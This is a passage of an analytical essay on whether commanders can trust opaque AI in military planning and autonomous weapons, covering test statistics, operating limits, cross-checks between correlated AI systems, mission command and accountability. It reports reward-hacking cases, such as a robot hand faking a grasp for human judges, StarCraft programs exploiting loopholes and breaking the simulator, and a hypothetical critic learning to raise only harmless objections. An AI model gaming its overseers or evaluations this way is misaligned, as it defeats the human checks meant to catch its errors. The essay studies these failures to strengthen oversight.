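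But people can misjudge what they watch. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment where people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The program learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Planning software that learns from officers' approval might also learn to produce plans that only look sound in a briefing, so a staff also needs checks that don't depend on how a plan looks.

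### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone completes 300 test flights without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate were 1% per flight, the chance of 300 clean flights would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, a clean record would be even less likely. The testers can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a rate of 0.9%. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with the same confidence, as long as *n* is reasonably large.

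| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often a force uses the drone and how much harm each failure does. At that rate, 500 missions would lead to about five attacks on wrong targets. Even if no disastrous mistakes occurred in 100 test battles, the number in the OpSim trial, that result would not rule out such mistakes in up to 3% of battles.

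The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the drone will meet. Three hundred flights over one range in a dry week sample only that week's weather. A simulator can supply as many trials as needed, and the OpSim program trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. But extra battles only measure more precisely how a plan does in the simulator. The flawed simulator would have let tanks cross impassable ground no matter how many times it was run.

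An enemy can deliberately make combat conditions differ from those in the trials. Suppose the drone's seeker ignores any vehicle under a striped tarpaulin, and one vehicle in 100 has such a tarpaulin during the trials. The testers correctly measure a 1% failure rate from this cause. Once the enemy notices the flaw, it will cover all its tanks with striped tarpaulins, and the seeker will miss nearly every tank.

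Armed forces therefore also use red teams, people who play the enemy and search for ways to make a system fail. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), by S. Tucker Browne of the US Air Force and Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, proposes a way to judge when military AI is ready, and recommends both red teams and testing under stress. It points out that a target-recognition system may excel in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage. A red team that spends a month trying to fool the seeker and fails can't turn that result into a percentage. The result is still better evidence of how the seeker would perform against an enemy than another 300 ordinary flights, provided the team is about as inventive as the enemy.

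### Limits on what the machine may do

Testing estimates how often a system will fail. Limits on what the system may do reduce the damage a failure can cause, and they can work even if nobody understands why the system failed. But each limit also rules out some solutions that would have worked. The table shows this trade-off for a drone ordered to silence an air-defence radar.

| Limit | What it guarantees if it holds | A novel solution that it excludes |
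| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | No strike outside the valley | Cutting the radar's power supply in the next valley |
| Duration | No strike after 30 minutes | Waiting all night for the crew to switch the radar back on |
| Target type | No intentional strike on anything but a radar | Destroying the lorry that brings fuel for the radar's generator |
| Permitted actions | No use of a forbidden method | Luring the crew into firing at a decoy, if the rules forbid decoys |

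Some limits are more likely to hold than others. A time limit needs only a reliable clock. An area limit requires the drone to know where it is, which an enemy can prevent by faking satellite signals. A limit on target type depends on the drone's ability to recognise targets, so a drone that mistakes a bus for a radar can obey the limit and still destroy the bus. A limit on the number of weapons is the simplest, because a drone with one warhead can make only one wrong strike.

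Engineers can make some limits more dependable by keeping them separate from the learned software. For example, a timer that disarms a drone's warhead is simple enough to test thoroughly, and engineers can build the drone so that its planning software can't change the timer.

However, no one can write a complete list of forbidden actions, because programs may find tricks that nobody has noticed yet. *AI Finds A Way* describes a StarCraft II experiment in which programs earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The programs learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator.

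Browne and Bailey acknowledge that strict rule-based checks might prevent creative solutions, but they favour caution because a system that pursues the wrong aim could be catastrophic. How much a limit restricts creativity depends largely on whether it forbids a bad outcome or an unfamiliar method. A rule against leaving a secure supply line would have prohibited Grant's march to Vicksburg. A rule that no unit may fall below two days of food and fuel would let a modern corps live partly off the land but still stop a plan that left out the fuel convoy.

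### Asking three machines

Hill and Blair propose that when operators cannot follow an AI system's reasoning, they compare the outputs of several independently developed systems and trust a recommendation more if different systems arrive at it. They borrow the idea from artillery, where a battery fires only if independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. If the AI systems disagree, people investigate, because the disagreement may reveal a bias, bad data or unpredictable behaviour.

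Agreement between systems is stronger evidence that they are right if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. If three systems are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that half of each system's errors are shared by all three, because the systems have data, methods or assumptions in common. In 5% of cases, something misleads all three at once. In the other 95%, each system errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. All three are then wrong together in about 5% of cases, 50 times as many as before. For simplicity, the table assumes that systems that are wrong all give the same wrong answer.

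| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three are right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| The systems disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |

A commander who trusted one system would be wrong one time in ten. If three such systems shared half of their errors, waiting for all three to agree would only reduce that to one time in 17. Shared errors also make the arrangement look better than it is, because the systems disagree only about half as often as they would if their errors were independent. A staff that chose systems by how well they agreed would tend to pick the ones with the most errors in common.

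Studies of language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

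*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In this small exploratory comparison of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all four models missed six of 46 difficult questions. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to do so with high confidence. The sample was too small to show reliably that their wrong answers matched more often than chance would predict.

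Three planning systems may seldom make exactly the same mistake, because a campaign plan can go wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question. But their mistakes could easily have the same cause. If three companies train their systems in the same flawed simulator, all three systems may send tanks over impassable ground. The systems may also agree on a bad plan because they all received the same false intelligence report.

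Hill and Blair suggest using systems with different algorithms or training data, which should reduce shared errors. An armed force can measure how well this works by giving the systems problems with known answers and counting the mistakes they share. It can also feed one system a false report to see whether the others detect it.

### The plan that only one machine finds

Agreement between independent systems is a poor test of a discovery. Suppose a brilliant plan exists, and each of three independent systems has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that all three find it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, while the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 38.4%. A rule that accepted only unanimous plans would therefore almost always reject this plan when a system found it. Greater independence makes agreement more reliable but makes the systems less likely to find the same unusual plan.

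A test on legal questions shows how much accuracy a majority vote among models can lose. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. On 22 questions, only one to three models were right, and they were outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

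The vote counted weak and strong models equally, so a panel of three strong systems might do better. Some of the lone correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, since each question had only four options. But nothing in the votes distinguished a lone model that was right from one that was wrong.

Hill and Blair's scheme brings in a person when the systems disagree, rather than simply letting the majority outvote the lone system. That person then faces the original problem of judging a strange plan. The disagreement can help if it clearly comes from an assumption the staff can check. If one system assumes that a road can carry 400 lorries a day and the others assume 150, the staff can send an engineer to look at the road. They cannot do a similar inspection to find out whether an enemy general will panic.

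Operators would do better to use the other systems to look for flaws in the unusual plan. A system that would never have proposed the march may still detect that the fuel would run out on the fourth day, or find a counterattack that would defeat the march.

When staff use one planning system to review another's plan, they should ask it for specific objections rather than a score out of ten. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A model that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer as wrong. A weaker planning system might likewise give a brilliant plan a low score, but if it objected that the plan would run out of fuel, an officer could check that.

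Engineers should also be careful about training the planner and its critic together. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment in which one program set physical challenges for two others and received more reward when the gap between their scores grew. The first program appeared to learn to tell the other two apart, then made the task easier for one and harder for the other. A critic whose reward depended on the planner's success might likewise learn to raise only harmless objections.

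### Starting small

An armed force can also introduce a system in stages, beginning where a failure would do little harm. Planning software might first run alongside a staff for six months without anyone acting on its plans. It could then schedule supplies for one battalion, later for a brigade, and only then propose operations. Each stage adds evidence of how the software performs with real roads and weather and, in wartime, against an enemy.

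The Pentagon already rates the maturity of new technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, from basic principles to proven use in operations. Browne and Bailey argue that this scale doesn't suit AI, because a prototype could reach level seven by working in an operational setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose judging a system by five criteria as it moves towards deployment:

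- *Alignment*: whether its behaviour matches the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement.
- *Justified confidence*: whether test results support trust in it.
- *Governance*: whether people oversee it and can stop it.
- *Data readiness*: whether its training and test data represent the conditions of use.
- *Human readiness*: whether its users know its limits and have practised with it.

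Under this proposal, a system with excellent test results would still need trained operators. Leaders could field a system with a known shortfall if the need were urgent, but they would have to plan for the added risk.

A record built up in stages applies to a particular version of the software. If a unit flies 100 missions a month and engineers retrain the drone every month, no version will complete 300 flights. The engineers can rerun old tests on each new version, as British rules require. These tests show whether the drone can still do what it did before, but they may miss a weakness that the retraining introduced. The enemy also learns from the early stages, so a drone that did well in ten small raids may face a prepared opponent in the eleventh.

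### Putting the evidence together

Tests, limits and monitoring produce a lot of evidence, and someone has to decide whether it justifies trusting the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, proposes organising this evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a particular claim about the system is true. The main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in use. Developers divide this into smaller claims and gather evidence for each.

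For planning software, one smaller claim might be that every plan gives each unit enough fuel. A separate program could check this by recalculating the fuel for 10,000 plans. Another might be that the plans can beat a competent enemy, which the developers could support only with exercises. A commander comparing the two would see that the evidence is strong about fuel but thin about the enemy.

The framework leaves the required level of performance and the acceptable level of risk to the people responsible for each system. Once the system is fielded, they must monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. JSP 936 is stricter about the worst cases. The UK Ministry of Defence says in it that "AI must not be adopted" where a system's complexity or unpredictability makes assurance too risky.

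There is less agreement about systems that perform well but that nobody can explain. The UK Ministry of Defence puts performance first. Browne and Bailey write that "unexplained intelligence is inherently untrustworthy" and would treat opacity as a shortfall that leaders must knowingly accept. For a planning system that will advise on one campaign, Browne and Bailey have the better case, because there may never be enough results to make up for the missing explanation.

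A defined scope is also hard to apply to novel plans. If it covers only operations with a secure supply line, the assurance case doesn't support a march like Grant's. Widening it to every conceivable campaign would require more evidence than anyone could collect. The British rulebook also calls for an expert to check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, but an expert might well reject such a march.

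### A plan that can be tried only once

The reckless-looking march that the planning system recommends to the stalled corps has no test record, and carrying it out once would add little evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the drone, one success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Grant's success at Vicksburg therefore doesn't show that his plan would usually have worked.

The staff can test the planning system instead. If no plan fails in 30 exercises, they can rule out a failure rate above about 10%. But the commander needs the failure rate for plans that look reckless, and if only three of the 30 did, the staff can't rule out a rate of 63% for those plans. If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, reckless-looking plans are worth following only if they succeed more than 75% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, the system would need 11 such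 plans to succeed in a row. An army could run enough exercises to test this, preferably against a red team that wants to win, although plans that succeed in exercises may still fail in a war.

Cross-checks are useful before the march because other systems can look for specific flaws in the plan. But they can't reproduce the most reassuring part of the artillery method, in which an observer watches the first shells land and corrects the aim, because the first real test of a campaign plan commits the army itself. An assurance case can at least show the commander which of the plan's assumptions have evidence behind them and which are guesses.

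The staff can start small if it divides the march into steps and identifies the last point at which the corps could turn back. Before that point, patrols can check whether the bridges will bear lorries and whether the farms have grain. A plan that depends on surprise allows fewer of these checks, because a patrol seen counting grain might reveal the plan.

Placing limits on a plan can reduce the harm if it fails, even when nobody can make it more likely to succeed. The commander could keep a division in reserve and hold enough fuel for a retreat. Suppose this reduces the harm from failure from three times the original gain to an amount equal to it. An attack with one fewer division would also achieve less, so suppose the gain from success falls by a fifth. The plan then has to work more than 1 / (0.8 + 1), or about 56%, of the time to be worth trying, instead of 75%.

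## Can a commander trust a machine as a capable subordinate?

A commander who tells a captain to hold a bridge until dawn doesn't know where the captain will place his machine guns, and normally wouldn't ask. Commanders have long relied on subordinates whose actions they can't predict in detail. If a commander could reasonably give a machine the same latitude, nobody would need to follow its reasoning step by step, and a novel solution from it would be no more troubling than one from a good captain.

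### Why mission command works with people

*Meaningful Human Command* traces mission command to the Prussian army. The United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all say they follow it, and NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command, though armies vary considerably in how they practise it. Mission command allows for surprises, and Australian doctrine describes initiative as a duty. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford two kilometres from the bridge, the captain should respond without waiting for permission.

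The commander knows the captain well enough to accept this. They have had the same training, so "hold" means the same thing to both. They share a purpose, so nobody has to tell the captain that the brigade will need the bridge tomorrow. The commander has seen the captain's record in exercises. The captain is also accountable. If he abandons the bridge for no good reason, he will have to explain himself and may lose his company.

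A captain's record is a good guide to how the captain will handle a bridge like the last one. At an unexpected ford, the commander relies much more on the captain's training and purpose. A machine can easily have a record, but it is much less clear that it can have the kind of purpose that helps in unexpected situations.

### Thin and thick trust

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) examines this difficulty for autonomous weapons. Roff and Danks's slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" trust from "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do because it has proved predictable and reliable in familiar conditions, and it is all that soldiers need in a rifle or a lorry. Thick trust means knowing why someone will act, based on understanding that person's values, beliefs and dispositions. Soldiers need it in one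 another because battles change quickly and no training can cover every situation.

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Thin trust requires strong predictability.
2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous adapts to changing conditions, and may do something new even in familiar ones. In war, it will therefore not be predictable enough for thin trust.
3. Soldiers who work with such a weapon therefore need thick trust in it.
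4. The weapon has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and the words people use to understand one another may not apply to it, particularly if it learns. The way armed forces buy weapons, train with them and deploy them also gives soldiers no chance to find out what guides the weapon instead.
5. So soldiers currently have no route to trusting it.

The slides call the result a paradox, because more autonomy leads to less trust in the machine. Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, and think armed forces may need all of them. A specialised handler could work with the weapon, as handlers do with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

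The second step is weaker than it looks because it doesn't distinguish a machine's results from its actions. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks describes a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. He can't know in advance how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. Uncertainty about its movements is harmless if it reliably finds the right people, but uncertainty about whom it will attack is a reason not to send it. Thin trust in results can be enough for a missile-defence gun that does the same job every day. Roff and Danks's argument is stronger when conditions are new, because a record of good results may not carry over.

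Thick trust may also demand more than a commander needs. Danks says in the interview that trusting a system in a novel situation requires understanding what it prioritises, how it values the world and what actions it has available. A machine can have priorities without having beliefs or feelings. An engineer can find a programmed system's priorities in its code. With a learned system, engineers know what they rewarded during training, but the rewarded behaviour may include driving tanks over impassable ground. A commander who asks only for the system's priorities is therefore asking about something it could have, although nobody may yet be able to identify them.

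### Sherman did not have to decide

Hill and Blair use the Vicksburg campaign to argue that trust can replace explanation. Sherman thought Grant's plan was reckless, but he "knew and trusted his superior" and carried out his part of it. They conclude that commanders should build confidence in opaque AI through experience with its results.

However, Sherman was the subordinate, and his duty was to carry out Grant's orders whether or not he believed in them. Grant made the decision and would have answered for a defeat. A planning system has no rank, so a commander can refuse its plan. Hill and Blair describe commanders as becoming "the agents" of an AI's strategies. Their analogy therefore puts the machine in Grant's place rather than in the place of a capable subordinate.

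President Abraham Lincoln is a closer match for the commander because he had the authority to remove Grant. After Vicksburg fell, Lincoln wrote to Grant that he had feared part of the march was a mistake, and that Grant had been right and he had been wrong. A superior can therefore sensibly let a subordinate carry out a plan he doubts, but Lincoln had good reasons to do so. Grant had captured Fort Donelson the year before, wanted the same victory as Lincoln, and stood to lose his command if he failed. Sherman or Lincoln could also have asked Grant what he was thinking. The case supports trusting a machine only so far as the commander has comparable reasons.

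Soldiers seem to care whether a human or a machine gives the orders. *Meaningful Human Command* cites a study by Lushenko and Sparrow, who found that American military cadets were more willing to serve in teams where humans directed robots than in teams where a machine gave the directions.

### The chocolate factory

Commanders might try to avoid the question of trust by having a person approve everything the machine does. Hill and Gerras (2024) argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that this will fail in high-intensity war. Their title comes from an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start hiding unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that none have got through and orders the belt to go faster.

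Hill and Gerras expect officers who approve a machine's recommendations to behave in much the same way. They may approve recommendations in bundles without looking at each one, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it shows them less information or handles more decisions by itself. The machine would then control most strikes in practice, even though humans officially controlled them all, and senior commanders might not know.

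The evidence comes from Lavender, a system Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer who used it said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. Another said he spent 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added value as a human".

These accounts support the prediction about behaviour, but they don't show that speed made it unavoidable. Checking 36,000 targets takes 200 hours at 20 seconds each and 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer checks would take 50 officers a month of eight-hour days. Some of the people on the list would have moved by then, but an army that wanted proper checks could have assigned more officers or approved fewer strikes. Extra officers wouldn't help a ship's crew with two minutes to stop a hundred missiles. The argument is therefore convincing for missile defence and large drone attacks, less convincing for target lists, and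 hardly convincing at all for a campaign plan that a staff can study for two days.

Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, though they say they take no pleasure in it. They argue that human approval of each action will become unworkable, but mission command doesn't depend on such approval even when the subordinates are human.

### Orders to an ambulance

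*Meaningful Human Command* builds on this point. Many states and campaigners call for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, and its four authors take this to mean direct oversight by an operator who can step in. Such oversight takes time and often a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam. They would move most of the control to before the mission. Testers certify the machine for a limited range of behaviour, and people train with it. The commander then states the purpose, the limits and the events that the machine must report. (The researcher S. K. Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea, which she modelled on the directives in which patients record their wishes about medical care in advance.)

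A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences keep rescue helicopters away, so the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track, and a slow, well-hidden route. The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him and leaves.

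On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3%. It finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, so it messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it later and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

A human driver who did this would deserve praise, but a badly designed vehicle might also exceed its limits whenever nobody could stop it. To tell a good vehicle from a bad one beforehand, the commander must know how it weighs a limit against the purpose of the mission. Danks thinks people need this knowledge in novel situations. Directive 3000.09 would require a weapon in this position to break off or get more input, but an ambulance that stopped at the tree might let its patient die. A commander could reduce the ambiguity by saying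 which limits the vehicle may exceed when it loses contact, such as journey time, and which it may not, such as the edge of a minefield.

Based on this story, the authors revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. Bunker thought that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. He gave a mixed answer on four other principles: shared understanding, following the commander's intent, working from mission orders and showing disciplined initiative. The authors agree with him about risk and trust but change all four mixed answers to yes, with conditions on two of them. The machine's understanding is only a working model of the mission, and its initiative has to stay within set bounds.

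A story can show what a commander should ask of a machine, but it is poor evidence that machines can do it. This vehicle understands the commander's intent because the authors wrote it that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also accept that the commander may trust the vehicle without the vehicle being able to trust the commander, and suggest that this may be enough for a bounded task. It probably is for driving a casualty to hospital, where the commander can state the purpose in a sentence and everyone can see whether the vehicle achieved it.

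### Handlers

Wood proposes building trust through long experience with one system. This resembles Roff and Danks's first remedy, but Wood develops it in more detail.

A handler's work begins while engineers are still training the system. The handler learns what data they use, watches the system make mistakes and tries to trick it into making more. In the field, officers give orders to the handler, who must halt a strike if using the system would put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining. Wood points out that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey at once. Two Labradors may both fetch on command, but a hunting dog will bolt after the object, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Somebody who watched the dogs' training would know which behavior to expect from each.

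Wood also argues that trust doesn't require transparency. He draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In Wood's view, extensive testing could show an opaque machine to be reliable and capable, and even ethical in a limited sense, if it always held back when civilians were at risk. Sincerity is harder, since it is unclear how a machine could be sincere. He adds that we trust people even though they are opaque too. That is true, but a captain can guess what a fellow officer wants because he has wanted similar things himself, an advantage nobody has with a neural network.

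The comparison with animals also fails in other ways, as Wood acknowledges. A fault in networked software can spread to many vehicles, unlike a frightened dog's mistake. If 200 vehicles run the same program, all of them may misread the same order on the same night, whereas 200 captains almost certainly wouldn't all do so.

Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, brought in a damaged robot and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together, and of another who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. He suggests pairing the handler with a program that engineers can load into a new vehicle if the old one is lost. Attachment can also mislead judgement. *Meaningful Human Command* describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might take this for loyalty, when it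 is caused by a quirk in how the software weighs familiar data. It would be dangerous for them to assume that the vehicle would protect the sergeant.

Wood sketches the approach but does not test it, and he leaves the practical details to further work. It would suit a bomb-disposal robot or a combat drone that one team uses for years, but it would be expensive for cheap drones that a force buys by the thousand and loses within weeks.

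### Literal orders, new software and punishment

Even with a good handler, a machine lacks some of what makes a captain trustworthy. It may lack the grasp of "higher level intent" that the old British definition of autonomy required, and so fall into specification gaming. People misread orders too. At Balaclava in 1854, British cavalry charged the wrong guns because their order was ambiguous. Armies reduce this risk by having subordinates repeat their orders and describe their plans, and a machine can do the same. If its plan includes destroying the bridge, the commander can reject it. This works for decisions the machine makes before it leaves, but it can't reveal a bad one the machine will make three hours later.

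A software update is a more serious problem because it can suddenly make the machine's record useless for predicting its behavior. A captain changes too, but usually slowly enough for the commander to notice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* warns that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The commander could refuse updates during an operation and treat each new version as a newly arrived officer who has to prove himself, but the old software may not keep up with changes in the enemy's jamming.

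Software has one advantage over human subordinates in that every copy of a version is the same, so one copy's performance in trials is evidence about all the others in similar conditions. A commander can learn very little about one captain from another's record.

Finally, nobody can punish a machine. The usual reply is that somebody else will answer for it. Danks says that in Western armed forces the person who deployed the weapon is responsible, which gives commanders a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. He therefore wants a person to decide before each mission whether to send the weapon, since it may be impossible to recall. He is wary of a remote off switch because the enemy would try to use it. Wood holds the machine's handler responsible, just as a dog's handler is responsible if the dog bites the wrong person.

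This reply works better for some purposes of punishment than for others. One purpose is to remove bad officers, and armies can withdraw or retrain a bad machine just as well. Another is to make other officers more careful. A machine doesn't fear a court martial, but its commander and handler do, and they can be careful on its behalf if they know enough about it. Punishing a handler because the supplier changed the software without telling him would not make the next handler more careful, and would probably make soldiers avoid the job.

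### Whether a machine can exercise judgement

Everything so far assumes that a machine could do a subordinate's job if people had good enough reasons to trust it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, denies that this is true of command. He starts from a model by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation, the step in which people use their experience, culture and knowledge of the situation to work out what their observations mean, whereas many readers take Boyd's lesson to be that the faster side wins.

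Like Hunter and Bowen, Johnson doubts that patterns in past data can prepare a machine for war, because the enemy reacts and small events can have huge effects. He draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used "genius" to mean the qualities that let a commander judge well under such uncertainty. Mission command requires some of this genius at every level. Johnson also regards a commander's intentions and moral leadership as human traits that machines can't supply. He doubts that armies can avoid the problem by using AI only for minor decisions, since these can have strategic consequences. For example, a drone could widen a war by following an enemy patrol across a neutral border.

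In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action. He warns against relying too much on numbers, citing the American "body count" in Vietnam. A machine rewarded for enemy deaths might pursue that number even more strictly than the generals did.

On the podcast War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, Hill and Gerras call the superiority of human intuition "a dangerous assumption". Some newer evidence supports their view. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, faculty panels gave the college's oral comprehensive examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and no examiner failed any of the models.

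The result is good evidence that AI can discuss strategy at the level expected of senior officers. But an oral examination is an indirect test of practical ability. It works for colonels because a person who can explain a campaign well has usually also spent 20 years moving real troops and supplies. A language model may be able to explain a campaign without being able to manage the troops and supplies in one.

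Johnson's claims about what machines cannot do may therefore become outdated, as similar claims often have. His point about intentions is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on how capable machines are. However good a machine's advice becomes, somebody has to decide what the war is for and which losses are acceptable, and answer for that decision.

A machine's good record may make human judgement worse. In his commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff cites the argument of John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Pfaff wants commanders to judge the whole team of people and software. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, so a machine's record is a good reason to trust it. The enemy's intentions are a mystery,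 so Pfaff wants staffs to keep asking whether the team notices what matters, gives plausible explanations and changes its mind when events prove it wrong.

### In command of a plan that nobody understands

At the US Army War College conference that Breaking Defense covered, several participants thought AI might force armies to redefine or abandon some traditional principles of war. These are rules of thumb, such as keeping plans simple, pursuing one clear objective and having a single commander.

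Armies value simplicity partly because tired people misunderstand complicated orders. Machines can carry out complicated orders exactly, so this reason weakens as machines replace soldiers. But simplicity also helps people repair a plan after something goes wrong, and people will still have to do that unless the machines can also repair plans.

The objective also changes, because soldiers need one aim that they can all understand, while an optimising program weighs many aims against one another. Somebody may have to tell it how many soldiers' deaths to accept to save 100 civilians. Commanders rarely put such trade-offs into numbers and might gladly leave the number to a programmer, but they would do better to set it themselves and see how changing it affects the plan. If a slightly different number turns an assault into a siege, the commander has learned that the choice depends on a moral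 judgement rather than on the software's superior tactics.

Conference participants were most uncomfortable about unity of command. They asked who is in charge when an officer approves a plan he cannot understand: the officer, the AI, the people who set its variables, or the people who programmed it. They reached no final answer.

*Meaningful Human Command* quotes Australian doctrine, which distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (make decisions and lead). An officer who approves a plan he can't understand still has the first three, but whether he has made a real decision depends on what he knows. He should be able to say what the plan is meant to achieve, what it puts at risk and what would make him call it off, even if he couldn't have thought of it himself and can't follow every calculation behind it. Suppose the plan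 is a march that depends on finding grain. He is in command of it if he knows this and will turn back if the first farms are empty, but he has given up the decision if he would stop only on the software's instruction.

A plan that nobody can explain makes leading harder still, because mission command requires telling subordinates the purpose of their orders. Suppose the software sends a battalion to a ford, and nobody at headquarters knows why. The battalion loses half its lorries on the way and can't reach the commander by radio. If its major knew that the move was meant to draw enemy reserves away from the main attack, he could light fires and make noise to achieve much the same effect with the troops he had left. Without knowing this, he can only keep driving towards the ford or stop.
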